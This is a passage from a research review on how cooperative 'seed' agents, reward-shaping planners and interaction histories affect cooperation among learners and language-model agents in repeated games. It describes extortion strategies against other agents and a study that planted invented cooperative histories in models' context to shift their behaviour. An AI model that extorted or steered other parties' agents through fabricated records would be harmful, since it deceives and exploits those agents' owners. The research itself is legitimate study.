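Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, used a different copying rule. Two agents meet, and the first copies the second with probability

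1 / (1 + e^(−β × (second's payoff − first's payoff)))

A higher β makes agents more sensitive to payoffs. The chance of copying someone who earns 0.5 less is 38% at β = 1 and under 1% at β = 10. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection always earns 0.5 more, with twenty zealots and a hundred ordinary agents, the equations give about 31 cooperators among the ordinary agents at β = 1 and fewer than one at β = 10.

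The details of the copying rule can even reverse the effect of adding zealots. In the *hawk-dove game*, an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 1.5 for defecting alone, 1 for joint cooperation, 0.5 for cooperating alone and 0 for joint defection, half the population cooperates when there are no zealots. When twenty zealots are added per hundred ordinary agents, and agents copy only those who earn more (the limit of Cardillo and Masuda's rule at high β), the number of cooperators among the hundred falls from fifty to forty. Counting the zealots, sixty of the 120 agents cooperate, so the overall share is still half. Under Masuda's rule with w = 1, the number of cooperators among the hundred ordinary agents rises to seventy, because agents pick role models in proportion to payoff and so sometimes copy a zealot that earns less than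 they do.

Cardillo and Masuda found a clear critical mass in the stag hunt, as in models of how conventions spread. In a simulated population of 10,000 with β = 10, almost no ordinary agents cooperated when zealots were below about 15%, and all of them did above that level. For an infinite population with the same β, they calculated a threshold of about 0.4 zealots per ordinary agent, or 29% of the total population. At β = 1, the threshold falls to about 0.08, or 7% of the total. At β = 100, they found no tipping point in the range they examined, which fits the best-reply calculation, where seeds must reach the edge of the basin on their own.

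The gap between 15% and 29% suggests that the existence of a tipping point is better established than its location. Their figures for Masuda's type of copying also conflict. The text gives a critical mass of 0.3 zealots per ordinary agent in all three games, but a table gives 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.06 for the stag hunt and none for hawk-dove. Masuda's own condition would give about 0.25 for the prisoner's dilemma with the same temptation and intensity of selection.

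In both models, every agent can meet every other. Cardillo and Masuda also placed a thousand agents on networks where each played with and copied only its neighbours, and all the ordinary agents started as defectors. When a few agents had far more connections than the rest, a critical mass appeared even in the prisoner's dilemma, at about 25% zealots. This result depends on adding up each agent's payoffs from all its games, which gives well-connected agents higher totals and makes others more likely to copy them. When they averaged each agent's payoff over its neighbours instead, the results for this type of network changed. They placed zealots at random, and placing them in well-connected positions might reduce the number needed.

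*Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023) compares AI agents that help everyone with AI agents that help only those they consider cooperative, in a human population playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Helping everyone produced more human cooperation when selection was weak, and helping selectively produced more when it was strong. This makes sense, since unconditional help gives people an example to copy while selective help changes their payoffs. A designer would need to know whether the population responds to examples or to payoffs before choosing which agents to add. Language-model agents could respond to both, since they may imitate behaviour in their context and also reason about payoffs.

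### Seeds that control what a partner earns

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player in a long repeated game can control the other's payoff much more precisely than a reciprocator does by rewarding cooperation. Their *zero-determinant strategies* enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. The strategies are named for a determinant in the proof, which they set to zero.

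Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The two examples below use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first follows from Press and Dyson's formula, and the second is their own example.

| Previous round | Holds the partner's score at 2 | Takes three times the partner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2/3 | 11/13 |
| Seed cooperated, partner defected | 0 | 1/2 |
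| Seed defected, partner cooperated | 2/3 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1/3 | 0 |

The first strategy gives the same average payoff to a partner that always cooperates and one that always defects. With the cooperator, the seed cooperates two thirds of the time, so the partner averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. With the defector, the seed ends up cooperating a quarter of the time, so the partner averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2.

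A learner has no reason to cooperate if its score never changes. But a seed can choose any target score from 1 to 3, and Press and Dyson suggest that it could vary the target according to how the partner has behaved over, say, the last thousand moves. A designer could use this to reward cooperation. The seed would have to change its target slowly, because a partner's tendencies show only over many rounds.

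The second strategy, extortion, ensures that the seed's score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. The partner can hold both of them to 1 by always defecting, but it does best by always cooperating. The seed then defects in four rounds out of eleven, so it averages 3.73 and the partner averages 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated partners that made small changes to raise their own score, and all of them ended up cooperating fully. They did not prove that this always happens. A partner that cooperates fully with an extortionate seed still earns much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so a designer who measures only cooperation rates could mistake extortion for a success.

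Tit for tat is the fair case of the same formula, with both players gaining equally. Generous versions share losses instead of gains. With a factor of 3, if the partner's average falls 0.2 below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, the seed's falls 0.6 below it. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies could replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy and resist replacement by others.

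Extortion does badly in large populations because extortioners meet each other, and when they do, each gets only the payoff for mutual defection. Adami and Hintze (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, and Hilbe and colleagues found that evolution stopped favouring extortion once populations exceeded about ten members. Extortion did much better when two separate populations played each other and one adapted more slowly. In one simulation, the slow population got over 90% of the gains from cooperation.

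Seeds have fixed behaviour, so they are as slow to adapt as an agent can be. A firm could use the advantage this gives them to extort other people's agents instead of making them cooperative on fair terms. An extorted agent's main defence is to recognise that the seed's owner could choose another strategy, and so refuse to cooperate, accepting a lower score in the hope of better terms. This works only if someone is watching the seed and willing to change it.

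These strategies are also much weaker in groups. Press and Dyson's theorem applies to two players in a very long match. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that in a game with many players who make mistakes, each has very limited control over the others.

### Temporary seeds and the choice between equilibria

A designer may be able to influence only some agents, and only for a while. *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, models this as an advertising campaign. An authority recommends an action to every agent, and each follows it with probability α. The others settle into an equilibrium among themselves, given what the followers are doing. The followers then stop following the advice, and all agents switch to best replies, one at a time, until none wants to change. The paper covers only games in which this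 process is certain to end. Agents react directly to payoffs, so they do not copy the followers.

Suppose a hundred people share a van that costs 10, although an equally good one costs 1, and each van's cost is split equally among its users. Each person pays 0.10, and anyone who switched alone would pay 1. If nine people follow advice to switch, a tenth person would pay 0.10 in the cheap van and about 0.11 in the expensive one, so that person switches too. Each switch makes the cheap van cheaper per person, and soon everyone is in it paying 0.01. They stay there after the advice stops. With only eight followers, nobody else would switch. If the expensive van cost 50 instead, a single follower would be enough, because people have more reason to leave a worse equilibrium.

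Balcan and colleagues studied games in which agents share the costs of the routes they choose through a network. They proved that any fixed α above zero brings the expected total cost to within a factor of order (log n)/α of the best possible, where n is the number of agents. Without help, the worst equilibrium can cost n times as much as the best outcome. The guarantee weakens as α shrinks, so it doesn't mean that a tiny campaign always moves the population to a low-cost outcome.

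Other games need far more followers. In a consensus game, each agent is penalised for every neighbour that chooses differently, so it copies the majority. Balcan and colleagues found that when agents have many neighbours, randomly chosen followers achieve almost nothing if they make up less than half of the agents, but lead to a near-optimal outcome if they make up more than half. In some job-scheduling games, every agent has to follow. For example, two jobs might run quickly on their own machines but slowly on each other's, and each might currently be on the wrong one. Even if every other job is placed correctly, neither gains by moving alone, because it would have to share its machine with the other job, which runs slowly there.

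A temporary campaign would also fail in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because agents playing best replies would go straight back to mutual defection when it ends. In the repeated game above, it could work if it lasts long enough for the ordinary agents to learn reciprocity from the followers.

A single well-placed agent can sometimes change the behavior of a whole group. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2011) describes a game where one central agent is connected to the n − 1 others. Providing a service costs an agent c, which is less than 1. An agent that doesn't provide it incurs a cost of 1 for each connection where the other agent doesn't either. In the bad equilibrium, all the outer agents provide the service and the central one doesn't. If one outer agent stops, the central agent incurs a cost of 1 and does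 better by starting. The rest of the outer agents can then stop too, and the total cost falls from c(n − 1) to c. The first outer agent helps the group by withdrawing its service, which an observer counting cooperative acts would probably record as a defection.

The advertising model assumes that followers obey regardless of their own payoffs. In *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (2013), Balcan, Blum and Mansour relaxed this assumption by letting every agent alternate between the advice and its own best reply for a period, then commit to one of them based on experience. Their positive results for consensus games still held, and the agents no longer needed many neighbours. An authority could therefore steer such learners by giving them good advice to try, without permanently controlling any of them.

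## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

In most of the models above, agents choose between complete strategies such as tit for tat and constant defection. A reinforcement learner has to discover a strategy one move at a time, while its partners are still changing theirs. Adding cooperative agents may therefore fail to make a population of learners cooperative, even when the same number would be enough in a population that copies strategies.

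### Two reciprocators among ten learners

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested seeding on ten Q-learners. Their simulation pairs agents at random in every round for a single donation game, in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. An agent can't count on meeting the same partner again, but it can see whether each partner has a good or a bad reputation. A central observer updates reputations after every encounter, using a rule known as *stern judging*:

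| | Partner had a good reputation | Partner had a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperated** | Agent's reputation becomes good | Agent's reputation becomes bad |
| **Agent defected** | Agent's reputation becomes bad | Agent's reputation becomes good |

If everyone helps partners with a good reputation and refuses the rest, nobody gains by doing anything else. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is successful, predict about 70% cooperation among ten agents with these payoffs. The Q-learners mostly defected, and cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation regardless of behaviour. Even when the benefit of helping was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%.

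An agent gains from cooperating to build a good reputation only if other agents act on reputations. While they ignore them, defecting earns more. The reputation system therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. The learners behave erratically at first, so their reputations carry little information, and by the time their behaviour stabilises they have learned to defect.

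Anastassacos and colleagues then fixed some of the ten agents as reciprocators, which cooperate only with partners that have a good reputation. When these reciprocators made up 20% of the population, the group shifted abruptly to reliable cooperation. The same share was enough in populations of other sizes.

A short calculation suggests why the shift comes at two seeds. Suppose a learner meets a partner with a good reputation, and all the other learners still ignore reputations. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 but gives it a good reputation for its next encounter, which earns it 5 if the next partner is a seed. With one seed among its nine possible partners, the expected gain is 5/9, or about 0.56, which is less than the loss of 1. With two seeds, the expected gain is 10/9, or about 1.11, which is slightly more. This is the c/b threshold from the previous section, and it would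 be lower in a game with a higher benefit. Anastassacos and colleagues ran their seeding experiments only at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, so they did not test that prediction.

The learners become reciprocators themselves for the same reason. A learner that cooperates with a partner of bad reputation loses 1 and gets a bad reputation, so defecting is better both immediately and in the next round. Learners therefore come to help partners with good reputations and refuse the others, as the seeds do. Each learner that adopts this behaviour also gives the remaining learners another partner who rewards a good reputation.

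The seeds also determine what the labels mean. "Good" and "bad" are arbitrary marks to a learner, so a population could cooperate equally well if everyone helped the partners marked "bad". With seeds present, this reversed convention disappeared in the long run.

The cooperation rate is an average over the whole population, so the seeds' own contribution must be subtracted. If all eight learners kept defecting, their reputations would keep switching between good and bad, and the seeds would help them whenever those were good. The seeds would therefore cooperate half the time, adding 10% to the population's cooperation rate. The rest of the increase is spillover, as the learned strategies confirm.

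Anastassacos and colleagues did not remove the seeds afterwards. Judging by the payoffs, cooperation would probably survive. If two defectors replaced the seeds, seven of each learner's nine partners would still reward a good reputation. A learner would then gain about 3.9 from a good reputation, more than the 1 it gives up to earn it.

### When the learners must judge each other

A central observer who applies a good rule helps a lot. In a harder version, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter, and the learners had to learn how to judge as well as how to play. They earned nothing for judging well. Without seeds, they quickly learned to defect, and once everyone defects, reputations can't be used to predict who will cooperate. When half of the population were seeds, cooperation among the learners reached only about 30%.

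Cooperation rose to 80% when Anastassacos and colleagues combined those seeds with an "introspective" reward. Each learner's reward became a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get by playing against itself. An agent playing against itself gets 4 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. In an actual encounter, cooperating costs it 1. Cooperation therefore increases the combined reward whenever the imagined game has a weight above 20%. (The formula and the accompanying text disagree about whether the best setting gives the imagined game a weight of 40% or 60%, but both are well above that.)

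This makes the 80% figure much less relevant to steering. Anyone who can add an introspective reward already controls every agent's training, so the 30% figure is the one that applies to seeding.

Seeds still help agents that have the introspective reward, by getting them to agree on what the labels mean. With a central observer and no seeds, nearly 90% of the learned strategies were conditional, but some agents helped "good" partners and others helped "bad" ones, so cooperation never exceeded 75%. Adding 5% seeds raised cooperation to at least 90%.

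More recent simulations also suggest that a reputation rule alone is not enough to produce cooperation. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), preset rules for judging others did not foster cooperation among learners on a network. Cooperation did spread when agents learned to assess their neighbours and adjusted their own rewards based on those assessments, though this again requires control over how all the agents learn. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learners with reputations can reach either high or low cooperation under identical settings, depending on how cooperators and defectors are initially arranged. The learners reciprocate in the high-cooperation outcome, while clusters of agents with good reputations never form in the other. A few well-placed cooperators might therefore decide which outcome such a population reaches.

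### How much a seed demands

A single seeded agent can be enough to spread cooperation if the other agents are ready to respond. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), one learning agent called COOPER joined a ten-agent network of defectors that take reputation into account. When COOPER occupied the best-connected position, gossip spread its good reputation through the network. COOPER also gave good assessments to agents that cooperated with it, and these agents then started cooperating with each other. However, the other agents appear to follow a fixed rule, cooperating once a reputation passes a threshold, so they did not have to learn that reputation matters, which was the hard part for Anastassacos and colleagues' learners.

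Reciprocators can also make learners less cooperative. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) mixes Q-learners with agents that cooperate only if enough of their neighbours do. Some of these conditional cooperators need only a few cooperating neighbours, while the more demanding ones need many. When there were few demanding agents, the learners kept cooperation at a decent level. Once the share of demanding agents passed about 40%, the learners' cooperation was no longer enough to meet those agents' threshold, so they stopped cooperating. The learners then had nothing to gain from cooperating and defected more.

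This may also explain why Anastassacos and colleagues' seeds worked so well. These seeds respond to the partner's latest move, so a learner can earn a reward by cooperating once, whereas a seed that waits for a whole neighbourhood to cooperate gives an isolated learner no such reward. A designer using reciprocators should therefore check whether they reward the small amounts of cooperation that learners produce early in training.

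### When agents choose their partners

In the studies described so far, learners were paired at random or by a network. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), sixteen learners pick their own partners after seeing everyone's last move. Each pair then plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Earlier work had found that partner choice could lead purely selfish learners to cooperate, because cooperators get picked more often.

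In this study only some of the learners are selfish. The others receive a "moral" reward in place of the game's payoffs:

- The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The kind agent gets a fixed reward whenever it cooperates.
- The equality agent gets more the closer the two payoffs are.
- The norm-following agent gets a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time.

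Four antisocial types have roughly the opposite rewards. Each population contains eight agents of one type and one of each remaining type, and trains for 30,000 episodes.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority were the most cooperative, at around 70%, but eight agents that nearly always cooperate can account for about 50 percentage points of that. The selfish agent mostly defected among kind agents. Among utilitarians it cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. It cooperated most with an equality-focused majority, at nearly 40%. That population was less cooperative overall than those with other prosocial majorities, so the overall cooperation rate is a poor guide to which agents will change a selfish one.

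The rewards suggest why. A utilitarian agent raises the joint payoff by 2 whenever it cooperates, whatever its partner does, so it learns to cooperate unconditionally. A kind agent does the same. A selfish partner gains nothing by cooperating with either, except perhaps being picked more often. An equality agent gets the same reward from mutual cooperation as from mutual defection, and does best by matching its partner. Because it can see its partner's last move, it may learn to copy that move, much like tit for tat, which would reward a selfish partner for cooperating. Tennant and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the equality agents cooperated about 40% of the time and this drove the selfish agent to do likewise. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

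The norm-following agents earned less in the game than any other type because they learned to seek out aggressive partners and cooperated with them nearly all the time. Their rule resembles reciprocity, but it gives them no reason to refuse a defector. They get a penalty only for defecting against a recent cooperator, so they can avoid all risk of a penalty by choosing partners that have just defected.

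The majority type made up half of each population, and those agents were still learning. The study is therefore better evidence of which kind of behaviour changes a selfish learner than of how few cooperative agents with fixed behaviour would be enough to change a group.

### What remains when the incentives stop

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tests what happens when the agent steering the others is removed, which none of the experiments above did. Instead of seeding the group with cooperative agents, it uses a planning agent that watches two learners play and can add to or subtract from their rewards. The learners follow the gradient of their own payoff and start with a 25% chance of cooperating. The planner stops after 4,000 episodes, and the learners continue for another 4,000. The percentages below are the probability that both cooperate.

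| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Hawk-dove game | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

With the payoffs used for the stag hunt, cooperating earns more than defecting once the partner cooperates over half of the time. The planner moved both learners past that point, so neither could earn more by going back to defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting whatever the partner does, so the learners went back to defecting as soon as the payments ended. In the hawk-dove game, cooperating earns less than defecting when the partner cooperates over two thirds of the time. At least one learner can therefore gain by defecting when both cooperate, and the results varied a lot between runs.

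Baumann and colleagues' learners have no memory, so they can't reciprocate. For agents that can reciprocate, the stag hunt result is the better guide to what would happen after removal.

The planner can still be necessary when it is hardly intervening. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once the learners mostly cooperated, punishing the occasional defection took less intervention than rewarding mutual cooperation, so the planner stopped giving those rewards and its interventions fell towards zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, switching it off at that point would bring back defection, though an observer who saw two agents cooperating with almost no intervention might conclude that the planner was no longer needed.

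A planner like this is also more powerful than most designers. In the main experiments, it could calculate exactly how its payments would affect the learners' next updates. When it had to estimate this from sampled play, mutual cooperation was only 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in the hawk-dove game, against 96% in the stag hunt. The average payments were also four to eleven times as large. When the planner could only move rewards from one player to the other, mutual cooperation still reached 91% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 69% in the stag hunt, where outcomes differed widely between runs. Redistribution helps little there because the planner needs to make mutual defection worse for both players at once.

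In some stag hunts, seeds could shift the group from hunting hare to hunting stag without any payments. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* includes a population of 100 Q-learners with payoffs of 8 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, 2 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and 1 when both hunt hare. Each learner acts at random 10% of the time, so a population of hare hunters still hunts stag in 5% of moves. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff once partners do it more than one seventh of the time. If the agents met at random, seeds that always hunt stag could raise the rate from 5% to one seventh by making up just under 10% of the population.

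### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An ordinary gradient learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. Baumann and colleagues' planner instead takes account of how the learners will change in response to it. They adapted this idea from Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs, then an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

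V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = learning rate × gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂

The partner's next change, Δθ₂, depends on θ₁. The LOLA agent can therefore accept a lower payoff now if this influences its partner's learning in a useful way.

For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the LOLA agent cooperates at a fixed rate, its partner will learn to defect whatever that rate is. But suppose the LOLA agent cooperates 60% of the time after the partner has cooperated and never after the partner has defected. The partner then loses 1 each time it cooperates but gains 1.2 on average in the next round, so it will learn to cooperate every time. It earns 0.2 a round on average, and the LOLA agent earns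 1.4, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

This is extortion, as in the strategies Press and Dyson described, but here an agent can learn it. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Baumann and colleagues point out that each shapes the other for its own advantage, which does not always promote cooperation.

LOLA also requires an assumption about how the partner learns. That assumption is wrong if the partner is also a LOLA agent, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner. Later methods avoid the explicit calculation by training the shaping agent over long periods that contain many of its partner's updates. They still need the shaping agent to learn slowly and its partner to learn quickly. A designer whose agent will interact with other people's agents may not know whether those agents learn slowly or quickly.

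### Varied training partners

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported cooperation between learners that make no explicit assumptions about each other's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* describes how they trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs from the last example. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents could see the history of the current game but did not know which kind of opponent they were facing. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms.

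Without the random opponents, the learners ended in mutual defection. They also ended in mutual defection when they met the same mix of opponents but knew from the start whom they were facing. The second result is more surprising because more information made the outcome worse. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can defect from the first round, while an agent that doesn't know has to work out its opponent's strategy from the moves and adjust during the game.

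Weis and colleagues tested the steps between varied partners and cooperation separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply. Its weights don't change during a game, so this is in-context adaptation.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking advantage of its tendency to adapt. Adaptation within a game thus makes an agent exploitable in much the same way as adaptation through weight updates.
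3. They paired two extortionate agents and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and the weight updates then reinforced this, so both became more cooperative over the course of training.

The third step is consistent with the earlier finding that extortioners do badly against each other, because those extortioners had fixed strategies and these ones learn. If two agents both keep the 60% strategy from the LOLA example, they will end up defecting against each other. But each gets back 1.2 for every 1 it gives up by cooperating, so each can gain by cooperating more. This calculation gives only the initial direction of change. The incentive could disappear if the agents also became more willing to cooperate after a defection, so the final outcome has to come from the simulations.

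The results of those simulations are encouraging but mixed. With the team's own algorithm, which predicts how a game will continue and favours moves with better predicted results, pairs of extortioners became cooperative. With a standard algorithm called advantage actor-critic, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection because training was unstable. The extortioner trained with the standard algorithm also scored about 1.25 a round against its frozen victim, more than it would have scored through mutual cooperation. An agent that adapts within a game may therefore lose to a partner that doesn't adapt to it.

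Using random opponents differs from placing cooperators. The random opponents are fixed agents and take up half the games, so they resemble a very large share of seeds in that way. But they are as likely to be uncooperative as cooperative, and they help by forcing the learners to adapt. To use them, a designer also needs control over how the agents train.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work for large AI models, which train on varied behaviour and adapt in context. This is still a hypothesis, because their agents were small networks that played a single two-player game.

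### Random partners and forgiving agents

Learners may also get enough variety from each other. *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games* (Merrill and McAvoy, 2025) simulated 50 selfish gradient learners whose strategies depend on the previous round. Each agent either kept the same partner throughout or got a randomly chosen one after every update. Each encounter was a repeated game, so an agent could still respond to what its current partner had done.

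Agents with fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma soon learned to defect and kept defecting. Those with random partners also moved towards defection at first, but then became largely cooperative. Random partners led to higher rewards in all four games tested. In one of these, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which repeated defection damages a shared environment, fixed pairs cooperated about two thirds of the time and randomly paired agents cooperated fully. Groups of about ten were large enough for cooperation to emerge consistently.

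Earlier studies had found that random pairing leads selfish learners to defect. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that these studies used Q-learning, single-round games or too little training. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners also used Q-learning and played single-round games, and they mostly defected until seeds were added. Some populations may need no seeds, so it is hard to say how many a population needs without knowing how its members learn.

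Starting strategies also affected the results. The populations with the most varied starting strategies ended with the lowest rewards, because many of their agents began almost certain to cooperate or almost certain to defect. Such agents learn very little from their payoffs, even when a partner is exploiting them. Agents controlled by neural networks were even more sensitive to where they started, and often failed to sustain cooperation from starting strategies that worked for simpler agents.

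Merrill and McAvoy attribute the reversal to forgiving agents, which are likely to cooperate even after a partner has exploited them. After 20,000 updates, extortionate strategies dominated, but some forgiving agents remained. By 100,000 updates, most of the population had become more forgiving and cooperative. They argue that an extortioner learns to defect more when paired with another extortioner, or even with tit for tat, whereas a forgiving partner can shift the extortioner's learning towards cooperation.

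This conflicts with the earlier calculation in which forgiving reciprocators needed a larger starting share than strict ones. The difference may come from how the agents learn. When agents copy successful strategies, a forgiving agent that earns little soon disappears. A gradient learner changes its strategy only slightly after each encounter, so a forgiving agent can stay in the population long enough to influence many partners.

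The evidence for this role is still indirect. The forgiving agents arose on their own, and their spread as cooperation recovers doesn't show that they caused the recovery. Merrill and McAvoy leave deliberately adding forgiving agents to future work. A useful experiment would add different numbers of them to otherwise identical populations, hold their strategies fixed, and remove them once the others had begun to cooperate.

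## Experiments on how interaction history changes language-model agents

The learners in the simulations above needed thousands of updates to change their behaviour, but a language-model agent can change within a few rounds by adapting to the interaction history in its context. This could make it more cooperative or more aggressive. For example, a record of defections may keep an agent defecting long after its partner would have been willing to stop.

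### How much of the past an agent can see

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with seven models whose weights anyone can download, none of them a frontier model. Two or three copies of the same model played a repeated game for up to 500 rounds. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, depending on the setting, and each setting had three runs. The prompt asked the agents to maximise their long-run payoff, gave a 99% chance of another round and had them reason in writing before each move. They couldn't send each other messages. There were four games:

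- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players kept one point or contributed it. Contributions grew by half and everyone got an equal share, so a contributed point returned only 0.5 to its contributor.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5. If the claims differed, both got the lower one, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher. Cooperating meant claiming 5.
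- In the trust game, mutual cooperation paid 10 each, mutual defection paid 4 each, and defecting on a cooperator could pay 20.

The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with 2 visible rounds and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
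| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as declining. Fifteen of these fell by more than 20 percentage points, but the count also includes Mistral's 3-point fall in the trust game. GPT-OSS-20B's large fall in the prisoner's dilemma, from 92.1% to 20.6%, was unusual for that game. Five of the other six models cooperated in nearly every round once they could see any history. With only five visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was already down to 36.2%.

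Models usually cooperated even less when they had no history. In the public goods and trust games, every model except Mistral cooperated less than 12% of the time without a history, since it had no way to reward or punish what its partners had done. Gemma's cooperation in the trust game rose from 1.4% with no history to 51.2% with two rounds, then fell to 9.5% with eighty.

Long histories also made runs with identical settings end differently. With 40 rounds of history visible, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, and the standard deviation was 47 points. That is about what you'd get if one of the three runs cooperated almost fully and the other two hardly at all. The simple learners described earlier also split this way, because of a few lucky or unlucky early rounds. Those rounds changed a probability in the simple learners, but for the language model, early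 rounds stay in the text it reads before every move.

### Replacing the record

To test whether the content of the history mattered or long prompts simply confused the models, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, Llama-4-Scout's from 2.2% to 87.9% and Gemma's from 9.5% to 84.0%. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36.3% and Mistral 45.4%.

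These figures are also higher than the same models' figures with only two visible rounds, which were about 51% for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma. The invented record hid old defections, but a long history of cooperation also seems to encourage cooperation in its own right.

Designers might be able to use this effect, since seed agents add cooperative rounds to other agents' records, but the record had to be overwhelmingly cooperative. When the 40 most recent rounds were real and the 40 before them were invented, Gemma and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11% to 12% of the time. If groups work the same way, a few seed agents would have little effect on an agent that mostly meets defectors.

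In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues showed models an invented record of past play that was either entirely cooperative or included some defections. The defections cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8% to 3.1%, and Mistral's from 52.4% to 28.8%. The two Llama models stayed near 100%. However, the share of defections in the record reflected each model's earlier play, so models that had nearly always cooperated may have seen almost none.

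The same problem affects the ten combinations that Liu and colleagues call "memory immune". A model that cooperates from the first round with a copy of itself never sees a defection, so its steady cooperation doesn't show how it would respond to one. (Some instruction-tuned models don't retaliate even when their partner does defect.)

### When one agent remembers more than the other

Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw 2 past rounds with a copy that saw 80. This is the closest they came to placing a cooperative agent with a less cooperative one, and the influence went both ways. In four of the five models tested, the short-memory agent cooperated 6 to 20 points less in the trust game than it did with another short-memory agent. The long-memory agent cooperated 2 to 8 points more than it did with another long-memory agent. For Gemma, the first fell from 51% to 38% while the second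 rose from 10% to 18%. Measured in percentage points, the less cooperative agent had the larger influence. (The short-memory agent was always player one, and payoffs in this game differ by role, which may explain part of the result.)

Liu and colleagues' figures for the three-player public goods game only partly support their description of long-memory agents as spreading distrust through the group. When two of three GPT-OSS-20B agents got long memories, the group's cooperation fell from 47.4% to 15.9%. Nearly all of the fall came from the long-memory agents' own defections. The short-memory agent cooperated 37.7% of the time, and if it had stayed at 47.4%, the group average would have been about 19%. With Llama-4-Scout, the same change raised the group's cooperation from 82.6% to 90.1%.

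### Suspicion and the models' written reasoning

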